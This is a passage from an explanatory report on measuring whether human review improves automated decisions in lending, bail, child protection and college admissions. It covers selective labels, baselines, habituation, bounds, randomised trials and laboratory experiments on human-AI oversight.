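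Reviewed cases can also make the system look better than it is, if the people with the least justified refusals are the least likely to ask for a review. Comparing later outcomes for people with and without a review doesn't solve this, because those who ask may be better organised and may find another lender sooner, whether or not the review helped them.

### Systems that depend on their reviewers

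The designers of a system usually know whether a human will check its decisions. A lender that expects reviewers to catch mistakes may set the system to refuse every doubtful application, but might choose a less strict threshold if it had no reviewers. "The machine alone" could therefore mean either the current system without its reviewers or the system the lender would run if it had none.

The choice of baseline can change the result. In the lender example, the system wrongly refuses 300 people, and review on request lowers this to 220. Suppose that without reviewers the lender would pick a threshold that wrongly refuses only 180 people but leads to more bad loans. Then the reviews help 80 people under the present settings, but 40 more people are wrongly refused than if the lender had never planned on reviews. The present settings are the relevant baseline for someone who has just been refused,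 but the alternative settings matter more to a legislator deciding whether lenders should rely on reviews at all. An evaluator who has stored the scores can re-run the decisions at several thresholds and report the results for both baselines.

Stored scores also help separate skill from leniency. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares each bail judge with an algorithm set to release the same share of defendants, and estimates the missing outcomes of detained defendants by extrapolating across judges. Because the release rates are equal, a judge who overrides the algorithm only because she prefers to release more people does neither better nor worse than the algorithm.

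The baseline also changes over time, because organisations train systems on data shaped by human decisions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes this for bail, where earlier detentions hide the outcomes that a risk tool should predict. Review can change the baseline too. If a lender's reviewers keep reversing refusals based on debts already repaid, and the lender retrains its system on the corrected decisions, the system stops making that mistake. The reviewers then have fewer errors to correct, so their contribution would appear to shrink in the error table even though they caused the improvement. If the reviewers were prejudiced, the system could learn that prejudice too and later agree with them more often.

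To measure the reviewers' full contribution, an evaluator needs the system as it would have been without them. Running a frozen copy from before the reviews began on new cases only approximates this, because the lender would presumably have retrained the system even without reviewers. A trial also gives only an approximation if the organisation retrains one system on the decisions from both groups, because the group without reviewers will then benefit from the reviewers' work.

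### Reviewers change with experience

People learn how far to trust a system, so a human check may have a different effect in its first week than a year later. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with this. They define four effects, and the invented figures for loan officers below illustrate them.

| Officers' experience of the system's output | Wrong decisions per 1,000 |
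|---|---|
| Never saw it | 60 |
| See it for the first time | 50 |
| Have seen it for a year and still do | 65 |
| Saw it for a year and then lost it | 70 |

The immediate effect is the change in errors when officers first see the output, here 10 fewer. The habituation effect is the difference between officers who are used to the output and officers who see it for the first time, here 15 more errors. The global effect is the sum of the two, 5 more errors than if the lender had never introduced the output. A week-long trial would therefore have shown a benefit, even though the tool does harm over a year. The skilling effect compares officers who lose the output after getting used to it with officers who never had it. Those who lose it make 10 more errors, perhaps because they are out of practice.

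Many trials randomise case by case, so that the same officer sees the output for some applications and not for others. An officer who decides a case without the output may have relied on it in earlier cases, so these decisions don't show how someone who has never used it would decide. Wang and Baiocchi show that such designs give biased results in three modelled situations, in which people gradually accept the output too readily, grow tired of alerts, or learn when to trust it. They propose randomising the decision-makers instead. Some always see the output, some never do, and the others start or stop seeing it at staggered times. This makes the estimate less precise, and the method assumes that nobody retrains the system during the trial.

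Their framework concerns advice given before a decision, but people who review decisions on request also become familiar with a system, mostly by seeing its refusals. They may learn less from this experience than one would hope. According to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), learning the correct answer after each case can help people judge both their own accuracy and the machine's. A reviewer who approves a loan may eventually hear that the borrower defaulted, but one who upholds a wrong refusal won't find out unless the applicant complains further. Selective labels therefore limit what reviewers can learn as well as what evaluators can measure.

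### Comparing reviewed and unreviewed decisions in a trial

Ben-Michael and colleagues developed a method that uses random assignment to deal with selective labels. They applied it to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges decide at a first hearing whether an arrestee must deposit cash bail or may leave on a signature alone. An algorithm scores the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. For each of the 1,891 first arrests in the data, the researchers randomly assigned the judge to receive the recommendation or not, with equal probability.

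The trial therefore compared a judge with and without advice. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that a study could also include a group in which the algorithm decides alone, and the same reasoning extends to comparing review with no review. What follows is an application of their method with invented numbers, not something they did. A lender randomly divides its applications. In one group the system's decisions take effect. In the other, staff check every decision beforehand and may change it in either direction. The results per 1,000 applications are:

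| | System alone | With review | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 650 | 700 | +50 |
| Approved and turned out badly | 120 | 140 | +20 |
| Approved and turned out well | 530 | 560 | +30 |
| Wrongly refused | unknown | unknown | −30 |
| Total errors | unknown | unknown | −10 |

Wrongly favourable decisions rise by 20, which the lender can observe directly. It observes none of the wrongly adverse decisions, and yet it can work out that they fall by 30. Let G be the number of applicants per 1,000 who would repay if they got a loan. Because the lender assigned the applications at random, G is the same in both groups, apart from chance. The system alone approved 530 of these people, so it wrongly refused G − 530. With review the number is G − 560. Subtracting one from the other gives 30 fewer wrong refusals, whatever G is. (The journal version of the article prints this step with the sign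 reversed, but its theorem is correct, and so is the step in the preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues.)

In total there are 10 fewer errors. With the weight w from the previous section, the loss changes by 20w − 30, so review lowers it as long as w is below 1.5. D’Amour points out that the comparison needs only two figures that many evaluators already collect, the number of approvals and the number of approvals that fail:

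Change in loss = (1 + w) × change in failed approvals − change in approvals

With w = 1 this gives 2 × 20 − 50 = −10, as before.

The number of applicants still wrongly refused after review is unknown. At least 560 applicants per 1,000 would repay and at least 140 would not, so G lies between 560 and 860. The system alone may therefore have wrongly refused between 30 and 330 people. If it was 30, review corrected all of those refusals, but if it was 330, review corrected only one in eleven. The trial can show that review helps on balance, but not whether it helps most of the people who need it.

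The method is less precise because it compares totals. With 1,000 applications in each group, the estimate of 10 fewer errors would have a margin of error of about 62. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, the lender would need roughly 79,000 applications in each group, unless it used other information about the applicants to make the estimate more precise. If reviewers could only reverse refusals, the lender could follow up the reversed cases directly instead of comparing the groups. With 30 good and 20 bad reversals among 1,000 applications, the margin of error would be only about 14.

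The method allows for staff using unrecorded information, such as hunches, phone calls or the look of a document, because random assignment still makes the two groups comparable. But it assumes that the assignment affects the outcome only through the decision. In Dane County, this assumption would fail if a judge told an arrestee about the recommendation and the conversation changed the arrestee's behavior.

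For human review, that assumption is harder to defend. A borrower who has talked to a loan officer may understand the repayment terms better and default less often. The officer may approve a smaller loan than the system would have, or approve it so late that the seller has found another buyer. G would then differ between the groups, and the subtraction would no longer work. The lender can fix the loan terms and send out all decisions after the same interval, but this makes everybody wait and removes the effect of delay, which must then be measured separately. The lender also cannot hide a review from an applicant who requested it.

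One case must also not influence another. Ben-Michael and colleagues limited their data to first arrests partly to make this assumption more credible. In their trial the same judge decided cases with and without the recommendation, so habituation is a possible source of error. Wang and Baiocchi report that an earlier analysis of the trial found no such influence, but that the test may have been too weak to detect it.

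### Bounds without a machine-only group

A group that has no access to a human may be unlawful under Article 22. The evaluator can then still compare the logged decisions of the system with those of the staff. Suppose staff decide every application, and the log shows what the system would have done:

| System's decision | Staff's decision | Applications | Turned out badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | 600 | 110 |
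| Approve | Refuse | 50 | unknown |
| Refuse | Approve | 100 | 30 |
| Refuse | Refuse | 250 | unknown |

The staff refused 250 applications that the system would also have refused. Any mistakes there count equally against both, so they don't affect the comparison. Of the 100 borrowers whom only the staff approved, 70 repaid and 30 defaulted. The system alone would have made 70 errors there and the staff made 30, a difference of 40 in the staff's favour. The staff refused the remaining 50 applicants, whom the system would have approved, so we don't know whether they would have repaid. If all of them would have defaulted, the system alone makes 50 more errors than the staff on this group and 90 more in total. If all of them would have repaid, it makes 50 fewer on this group and 10 fewer in total. From these data we can conclude only that the system alone would make between 10 fewer and 90 more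 errors than the staff per 1,000 applications.

Ben-Michael and colleagues call such limits sharp bounds, meaning the narrowest that the data allow without further assumptions. Their width depends on how often staff refuse someone whom the system would have approved. If both kinds of error count equally, each such case widens the range by two errors, because either the staff or the system may have been wrong. In Dane County, the judge imposed cash bail against a recommendation to release in 9.4% of cases decided without seeing the recommendation and 7.4% of those decided with it. Taken separately, these groups would leave ranges of about 19 and 15 percentage points. The final bounds were still narrow enough to indicate that the recommendations alone would have led to more needless cash bail than the judge imposed.

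When staff approve someone the system would have refused, the bounds don't widen, because the approval reveals the outcome. Staff who can only reverse refusals never refuse someone the system would have approved, so the bounds narrow to a single figure. The bounds widen as w grows, since the applicants refused only by staff might all have been bad risks. Small samples add ordinary statistical uncertainty.

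A second randomly assigned group of staff narrows the range, even if the system never decides alone. Suppose these officers decide without seeing the system's output. Of every 650 applicants whom the system would approve, they approve 605, of whom 510 repay and 95 default. The original officers saw 490 repayments and 110 defaults among 650 such applicants. Since random assignment makes the two sets alike, at least 510 of each 650 would repay and at least 110 would default, which leaves 30 outcomes unknown instead of 50. The system alone would then make between 10 fewer and 50 more errors than the original officers. D'Amour explains that the evaluator can't add up everyone whom either group approved, because no applicant went through both procedures and so nobody knows how far the two sets of repayers overlap. Recorded details about the applicants can narrow the bounds further, as Ben-Michael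 and colleagues note, though this makes the bounds harder to estimate.

Assuming that the officers' refusals are no worse than random picks would also narrow the range, but that assumption may be false. If it held, the 50 disputed applicants would default at least as often as those the officers approved. At least 9 of them would then default, and the system alone would do worse than the staff across the whole range. But an officer who refuses people for changing jobs often may choose worse than chance.

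If a machine-only group is possible after all, the log becomes even more useful. In the trial above, the system alone approved 650 people, and 120 of them defaulted. Staff approved 600 people whom the system had also approved, and 110 of those defaulted, so about 10 of the 50 that staff refused would have defaulted and 40 would have repaid. Staff thus corrected 80 errors (70 wrong refusals and 10 wrong approvals) and introduced 70 (40 wrong refusals and 30 wrong approvals), a net gain of 10.

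### Designs that leave the right in place

Evaluators can often randomise something other than the right to a review. The simplest option is to give some people more than the law requires. The lender could pick 300 of its 1,800 uncontested refusals at random and have a reviewer examine them unasked, while everyone else keeps the right to request a review. If the reviewer works as well as before, he will correct about 27 wrong refusals and wrongly reverse about 27 right ones. This measures the effect of review only for people who don't ask for it. The lender already has the baseline for people who do ask on file.

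The lender could also randomise how easy it is to ask for human review. Suppose it sends 1,000 refused applicants its standard letter and another 1,000 a letter with a partly completed request form. With the standard letter, 100 people ask for review, and a panel confirms 40 of the reversals as corrections. With the form, 250 people ask, and the panel confirms 72. The additional 150 requests produced 32 corrections, or about one in five, compared with two in five among the people who would have asked anyway. The comparison is valid if the form changes results only by prompting requests. It measures the benefit for people who need a prompt, whom a study of existing requests would miss.

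An organisation that can't review everything at once can randomise the order. If a benefits office plans to re-examine all recent refusals over four weeks, it can draw lots for the order. Until their turn comes, the people at the end of the queue show what happens under the system's decision alone. This can reveal quick effects, such as missed rent, but not whether a borrower repays over three years. Delay can be harmful, so the design is easier to justify where staff shortages would cause a queue anyway. People who have requested a review should stay out of the lottery, or at least get their answer within the GDPR's time limit.

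Finally, a lender could approve a random ten of the 50 applicants whom the system would approve and the officers want to refuse, then see how many repay. No applicant would lose a review or a loan, although some might end up with a debt they can't pay. Lenders may be reluctant to try this because they would bear most of the cost. Ten cases would be too few to show much, but repeating the exercise over several years would replace the widest part of the bounds with observed outcomes.

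## Laboratory and online experiments

In a laboratory, researchers can fill in the whole error table. They pick cases with known answers, such as fake hotel reviews, so they have a reference verdict for every case and avoid selective labels. They also have the system's output for every case, because they built the system or wrote its answers. They can randomly assign participants to decide alone or with the system's help, and compare both groups with how the system performs alone. A bank can rarely do all of this with real applicants.

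Most of these experiments study human involvement before a decision is made. Participants see a recommendation and then decide. Even the experiments that come closest to a review leave out the person who requested the review.

### People, machines and both together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment had to report how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. Because the studies measured different things, Vaccaro and colleagues expressed each comparison as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

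People with AI did better than people without it (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07). Neither comparison quite fits someone facing an automated decision, whose baseline is the machine alone, even if a human would have done better. On average, adding a person improved on the machine only when people alone did better than the AI alone. In those cases, the combination beat people by 0.46 and the AI by even more. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54.

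Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one study that used the same interface and participant pool, and an equally accurate AI, for different tasks. The last row of the table shows the human's net effect compared with the AI alone.

| | Spotting fake hotel reviews | Identifying birds in pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 55% right | 81% right |
| AI alone | 73% right | 73% right |
| People with AI | 69% right | 90% right |
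| Net effect per 100 decisions | −4 | +17 |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves and when to trust the machine. This is a hypothesis. Another is that people and software make different mistakes with birds, which would give each more of the other's mistakes to correct.

The experiments give less reason to expect human oversight of lending or benefits decisions to help if an organisation automates because the software outperforms its staff. If it automates because software is cheaper, its staff may still be the better judges, and the experiments give more reason to expect a human check to help. Almost all the variation between the results (97.7%) reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, so the average does not show how well a particular bank's reviewers would do. Explaining the AI's output and stating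 its confidence, two remedies that regulators like, did not make a significant difference.

Most of the systems in that collection were conventional software, not language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI. By 26 October 2026 they had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with generative AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 comparisons included the AI alone, and in these the combination again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). This loss is larger than in the 2024 analysis, but the two intervals overlap, so the problem may not have grown.

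Language models therefore don't seem to have changed the overall result, although the evidence has weaknesses. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, while the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The collection also mixes gains in accuracy with gains in speed and creative quality, which do little for someone who was wrongly refused.

Both collections hint that reviews may work better when people and software do different parts of the task. The 2024 collection had only three experiments that divided the work this way, too few to show a reliable gain. In the 2026 collection, experiments that divided the work had better results than those that didn't, compared both with people alone and with whichever did better alone, people or software. In a loan review, dividing the work could mean that the reviewer checks whether the listed debt still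 exists, which the machine can't do, instead of repeating the machine's work by scoring the whole application again. But Vaccaro and colleagues caution that their comparison is exploratory, because experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways too.

### Overseers of a biased system

Researchers have used the same kind of experiment to study equal treatment as well as accuracy. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to estimate the risk of releasing defendants before trial, and showed some of them the prediction of a statistical risk tool. Those who saw the prediction were still less accurate than the tool alone. They also followed it more readily when it rated a black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk. Testing only the tool would not have revealed this disparity, because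 it arose from how people used the scores.

A follow-up by Green and Chen (2019), *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, varied how people received the tool's advice. Participants were most accurate when they recorded their own estimate before seeing the tool's and then gave a final answer. They were less accurate when they saw the tool's estimate at the start or did not see it at all.

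The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested whether professionals do better than these lay participants, with 1,411 people who work in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. In the experiment, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), 528 members of the public first played the applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, to represent doing a job, and decided how much borrowed money to give back, to represent repaying a loan. The researchers therefore knew how every applicant had performed. Each professional then made twelve choices, each between two applicants, and earned more if a chosen applicant had done well.

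About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" system, which ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" system, which used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

Without a system, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair system, the advantage for women disappeared, but the nationality bias remained. With the generic system, they disfavoured both women and Italians. They followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one, despite the warning. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that human oversight does not prevent discrimination by such a system. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the Commission, added in its summary of the study that oversight may even perpetuate discrimination.

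This conclusion depends on the baseline. Seeing the generic system's grades made professionals' decisions worse for women than those of professionals who didn't see them. The automated baseline would be the system choosing alone, which would probably have disadvantaged women much more than the professionals did, because it would have followed its own grades every time. The professionals followed the advice only loosely, and picked an applicant about 55% of the time even when the system's overall grade for that applicant was two steps higher. For women, a warned professional was probably better than the system alone, but worse than a professional who had never seen the grades.

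The professionals also earned less because they followed the advice only loosely. Most would have earned significantly more by always following whichever system they had, and those with a system earned no more than those without. Departing from the advice seems to have reduced the benefit of the system's accuracy along with the effect of its bias. The choice of reference verdict matters here as well, because an evaluator who looked only at performance would have preferred the generic lending model, which was discriminatory. In the researchers' tests, it was right 91.7% of the time and the fair model 84.5%.

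Thirteen of the professionals later took part in interviews and workshops. They saw their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They asked for better guidance on when to override a recommendation, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. This was a very small group of volunteers, but their view of their role is directly relevant to Article 22, where the reviewer is normally an employee too.

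### Monitors who can change the result

The professionals chose between two people, each shown with a grade. In other experiments, the machine's answer is already filled in and the participant decides whether to change it, which is closer to reviewing an automated decision.

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people, just over half of them students at ETH Zurich, to predict how American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as their favourite subject and their family's social status. They chose whether to receive estimates from a statistical model or from another person, knowing that both were wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. One group had to accept the estimate as their final answer, while the other could change it first. The first group is close to an automated baseline,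 although about a third of its estimates came from a person.

The estimates were off by 17.4 percentiles on average when participants couldn't change them and by 18.0 when they could, a small but statistically significant difference. Participants changed 63% of the estimates, so rubber-stamping does not explain it. But they changed the worst quarter of the estimates, those at least 26 percentiles off, less often than the rest (60% against 64%), and by less when they did (9.6 percentiles on average against 11.3).

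Sele and Chugunova conclude that the monitors failed as an "emergency brake". One reason may be that the participants had only the nine facts that the model had. The model's very bad estimates are probably for students who did far better or worse than those facts would suggest, and nothing on the screen would show this. If so, more attention would not have helped the monitors, because they lacked the evidence to see the error. The applicant who sends her bank a receipt for the repaid debt supplies the kind of evidence they were missing.

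Whether reviewers see a system's rating before or after making their own judgment may also matter. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, had 150 lay people in Spain read witness statements about three crimes. An invented AI system rated the defendant's probability of guilt as high or low, and participants clicked a button to confirm or modify the rating. The researchers copied this procedure from RisCanvi, software that officials in Catalonia use to rate prisoners' risk of reoffending. In the third case the rating always contradicted the testimony. Half the participants saw the rating first, and the others gave their own judgment first.

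In that third case, 66.2% of participants who judged before seeing the wrong rating were right, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen it. But judging first gave little lasting protection. When the first group then saw the rating and had to confirm or modify it, only 43.2% gave the right answer, not significantly more than the 34.2% in the group that saw it at the start. Of the 150 participants, 25 accepted the wrong rating outright and another 67 chose a "medium" probability of guilt, so counting only confirmations would have missed most of the wrong answers.

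In the two cases where the rating was correct, 63.2% of those who saw it before judging got both right, against 35.1% of those who judged first. In a second experiment, with 260 people, nine cases and a finer scale, participants again judged less accurately after seeing a wrong rating.

Someone who reviews a decision on request knows from the start that the system refused the application, like the group that saw the rating first. A lender could hide the refusal by mixing contested files with new ones. The results suggest that the lender should then let the reviewer's own decision stand, because showing reviewers the system's verdict afterwards removed much of the benefit of hiding it at first. But this makes sense only if the reviewer judges contested files better than the system does.

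### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who ran the 2019 experiments with Chen, later examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that prescribe human oversight of public-sector algorithms. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022), he argues that these policies are flawed because most research suggests that people cannot reliably perform the oversight they require. He concludes that the policies do harm by giving agencies a false sense of security about faulty systems and letting vendors and agencies shift blame for mistakes to the front-line employees who were expected to catch them.

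Green wants agencies to justify each system in writing before they use it, with evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and to obtain public approval. He does not want to ban algorithms from government or let them make decisions without oversight.

The experiments only partly support the claim about ability. People corrected the bird classifier very well, so "cannot" is too strong in general, though "cannot reliably" may be right. The professionals often went against the system, and the monitors in Zurich changed most of the estimates they received, so the results also don't fit the familiar picture of an overseer who approves everything. These overseers had trouble choosing when to intervene, which Guo and colleagues would call discrimination loss. Training that only made overseers more sceptical would therefore produce more overrides, but perhaps not better ones. This also strengthens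 Green's case that agencies should test their oversight first, since they would have less need to if a warning about automation bias could solve the problem.

Laboratory experiments can hardly test whether oversight rules make governments careless. The nearest evidence comes from Sele and Chugunova. When participants could adjust the estimates, they chose the algorithm over the human source about 73% of the time, compared with 66% when they could not. They were also more confident in their answers (48 against 41 on a scale of 100) but less accurate. Being able to adjust the estimates made people more comfortable with the algorithm without improving the results, which is the effect Green fears on a larger scale. But the participants were students choosing a source of estimates, which is very different from a ministry buying software.

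Human intervention has had mixed effects on racial gaps in working institutions. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who narrowed the gap between the rates at which black and white children were selected for investigation from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%. It also cites judges in Kentucky whose overrides widened a racial gap. Both groups were experienced, so expertise alone doesn't determine whether a human check helps.

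Others accept much of this criticism but still support human oversight. The EDPS (2025), the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions, lists among the mistaken assumptions about oversight that operators know what to do, are able to do it and have fitting intentions. It recommends that organisations take measures such as giving the people who oversee systems stable, healthy and fair working conditions. Green also puts the responsibility on the institution, but he and the EDPS differ over whether an agency must show that its oversight works before it may switch the system on.

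*Better Together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, counts accountability and empathy as parts of fairness, alongside non-discrimination. If that is right, a human reviewer who corrects no errors may still benefit the people affected. None of the experiments above could detect this benefit, because the people affected never meet the person who decides. But an organisation that defends its reviewers on this ground can no longer claim that they protect people from wrong decisions.

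The scope of Green's argument matters most for the right to intervention. He defines human oversight as a person's judgment at the moment when an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision, which is prior human involvement. A review that starts weeks later, with a complaint and new documents, falls outside this definition. Green also objects that people often lack the means to challenge automated decisions. His demand for evidence before adoption applies equally to a bank's review procedure, but his evidence that people fail at oversight may not apply to it.

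### How far the results carry over

The hiring and banking professionals also let a biased system influence them, which weakens the common objection that participants are amateurs. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant, though in the 2026 collection crowd workers gained less from AI than other people did. But the hiring and banking professionals were not using their full expertise. They judged strangers from six characteristics, without a conversation. Those from human resources judged how well the strangers would add up numbers, and those from banking judged how much borrowed money they would give back.

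The stakes were also low. The professionals earned about five euros on average, and the Zurich students a bonus of about six Swiss francs. None of them had to deal with applicants, a backlog of files or a manager who would ask about a default. Real responsibility could change the results in either direction. An officer may read a file more carefully when someone's home depends on it, or may uphold refusals because they are the safer choice for him. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) add in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on algorithms in criminal courts, that experiments simplify the information that real judges have. A judge in court may notice remorse, which the software doesn't record, but may also be swayed by a defendant's demeanour, which is a poor indicator of risk.

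The error rates in these experiments are artificial, which can reverse a result. In the experiments by Agudo and colleagues, a third of the ratings were wrong, and in the hotel-review study by Schemmer and colleagues, half of the advice was. Suppose an overseer corrects 40% of a system's wrong decisions and changes 5% of its right decisions to wrong ones. If 300 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, she corrects 120 and introduces 35 errors, so 85 more people get the right decision. If only 30 are wrong, she corrects 12 and introduces about 48 errors, so about 36 more people get the wrong decision. Her corrections and new errors are equal in number when one decision in nine is wrong. An overseer who looks useful in the laboratory may therefore do harm when she checks every decision of a fairly accurate system, even if the rarity of errors doesn't make her less watchful.

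When humans intervene only on request, a high error rate may be more realistic. In the lender example, half of the contested refusals were wrong. So laboratory error rates could be roughly right for a reviewer of complaints but far too high for an officer who sees the whole caseload.

The more serious gap is in the information participants had. Those in Zurich and in the Joint Research Centre's study saw no information that the system lacked, and the Spanish participants had testimony but could not question a defendant. An experiment closer to Article 22 would begin with a refusal and let the refused person respond, sometimes with proof of a mistake, sometimes with a true but irrelevant story, and sometimes with a false one. It would measure how often reviewers changed the decision in each case and compare those rates with the rate among reviewers who received the same file without a response.

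## Randomised trials in working institutions

A few institutions have let researchers randomise part of how they make decisions about real people. The stakes are higher than in a laboratory, because an arrestee may have to find bail money and a child may stay in a dangerous home. But researchers have less control. Of the five trials in the table, only one had a group in which software decided alone, and none tested a review that the person affected had requested.

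| Decision | What the researchers varied | Decisions by the system alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bail in Dane County | Whether the judge saw a risk score | Not tried, bounded afterwards |
| College admissions | Which of two scores the officers saw | Not tried |
| Child-protection investigations | Whether social workers saw a risk score | Not tried, bounded afterwards |
| Trade credit | Whether lenders could adjust the score with a slider | Not tried |
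| Car loans | Whether staff or software decided | Observed |

### Bail hearings in Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues illustrated their method with a trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that bases its risk scores mainly on age and criminal record. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure. Court staff calculated the scores for every case. If the case number ended in an even digit, the judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them. Otherwise the judge received no printout. In both groups the judge read a police officer's account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the defence lawyer about the arrestee's job and family, none of which went into the scores.

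In the 943 first arrests without a printout, the judge's decision differed from the recommendation 284 times (30.1%). In the 948 cases with a printout, it differed 232 times (24.5%). In both groups, most of these decisions were more lenient than the recommendation. The share of arrestees who had to post cash bail was almost the same without the printout (25.2%) as with it (25.6%), so the recommendation seems to have had more effect on which arrestees had to post bail than on how many did.

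Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's error rate. Without the printout, the judge released 705 of 943 arrestees on a signature, and 211 of them committed a new crime. With it, the judge released 705 of 948, and 202 committed one. If both kinds of error count equally, applying the formula introduced earlier to these published counts gives a rough estimate of 1.7 fewer errors per 100 cases with the printout. The margin of error is about 7, so the printout could have prevented up to about nine errors per 100 cases or added up to about five.

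By the bounds described earlier, the score alone would have made significantly more errors than the judge on missed court dates and violent crime, whether or not the judge saw the printout, especially by imposing needless cash bail. In the group without the printout, for example, the score recommended cash bail for 195 people whom the judge released. Only 36 people released in that group committed a violent crime, so bail would have been needless for at least 159 of the 195. The judge demanded bail from 89 people whom the score would have released. Even if bail was needless for all 89, the score alone would have imposed needless bail on at least 70 more people than the judge did.

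This is evidence that the judge protected arrestees from wrongly adverse decisions, but it isn't clear evidence that the judge assessed individuals better than the tool did. The tool recommended cash bail for 36% of arrestees, and the judge imposed it on 25%. When the outcome to be prevented is as rare as violent crime, almost all cash bail counts as needless, so the harsher decision-maker nearly always scores worse. The county could have reduced the difference by loosening the tool's formula.

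These are interim results, from roughly the first year of a trial that ran for two and a half years. Ben-Michael and colleagues ask readers to treat them as an illustration of the method, although their article appeared in September 2025, after the final report. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results for cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, with a two-year follow-up. The judges, whom it calls commissioners, moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among arrestees who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% were released on a signature when the judge had the scores and 58% when the judge did not. But 28% of arrestees committed a new crime in the group with scores and 27% in the group without. There was also no significant difference in missed court dates, violent crime,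 days in jail before the case ended, or racial fairness.

Griffin and colleagues conclude that the tool "simply had no effect". The lack of significant differences doesn't prove this, but it is more convincing here than in the smaller interim sample. They suggest two reasons and call both uncertain. The scores may have predicted risk poorly in Dane County, where people with high and low scores missed court at similar rates. And bail may seldom change what people do. They estimate that only about 5% of arrestees would misbehave if released on a signature but not if given cash bail. If so, crime and court attendance can't show whether bail decisions improved, because most people would have behaved the same way after either decision. The summary doesn't compare the judges with the score alone, so only the interim data support the finding that the score would have been harsher than the judges.

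The printout may also affect groups differently, which the average does not show. In the interim data, 21% of women and 26% of men had to post cash bail without the printout, compared with 16% of women and 28% of men with it. The gap grew from about 5 percentage points to 12. Imai and colleagues call their evidence on gender suggestive, and found no substantial effect on racial differences.

All the interim cases came before a single judge. Adding cases makes the estimate for that judge more precise, but another judge might have ignored the printout or followed it without question. The measured difference could also have shrunk if the judge got used to the tool and started to apply its logic to every case. According to Griffin and colleagues, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer had the printout too. A defence lawyer who warned a client about a high score could have influenced whether the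 client came back to court, and the method assumes this did not happen.

Nobody in Dane County asked for a review of a score. The nearest equivalent was the defence lawyer's chance to tell the judge about the arrestee's circumstances. This may be one reason the judge was less harsh than the score, but lawyers spoke in both groups, so the trial can't isolate the effect. The arrestees may have gained more from a simpler change, to the timing of first hearings. According to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*, the county made this change early in the work so that people would see a court official sooner.

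### Two scores for the same college applicant

The admissions experiment by Lee and colleagues tested whether the arbitrary part of an applicant's score affects staff decisions. Two equally accurate models can score the same person differently, so an applicant's score depends partly on which model the institution happens to use. If human review is a safeguard, that choice of model should not determine who gets in.

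Lee and colleagues worked with a highly selective American university during the 2021–22 admissions cycle. The university had made standardised tests optional and wanted a score that would help its officers divide their attention among a growing number of applications. The researchers built two models from the same kinds of information, training one on the previous year's admissions decisions and the other on the previous two years'. Each model gave every applicant a score from 1 to 10. The models performed similarly overall but gave different scores to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which score the officers saw, and the officers didn't know which model had produced it.

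This design avoids the ethical problem of deliberately showing officers a misleadingly low score for a real applicant, because neither model was known to be worse. When the two models disagreed, chance determined whether officers saw the applicant's higher or lower score.

Among the 14,305 applicants whose scores differed, those whose higher score was shown to officers were 0.42 percentage points more likely to be admitted, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). The effect didn't grow consistently with the gap between the scores. When the first model's score was three points above the second's, applicants did significantly worse if officers saw the higher one, which makes little sense as a response to the score and is probably noise. Lee and colleagues also detected no effect in any demographic group they examined.

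They conclude that their data rule out effects larger than roughly one percentage point. But only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so a one-point effect would raise a person's chances by about a quarter, and the best estimate of 0.42 points would raise them by about a tenth. The experiment therefore rules out a large influence on the intake as a whole, but the effects it doesn't rule out could still matter to an applicant.

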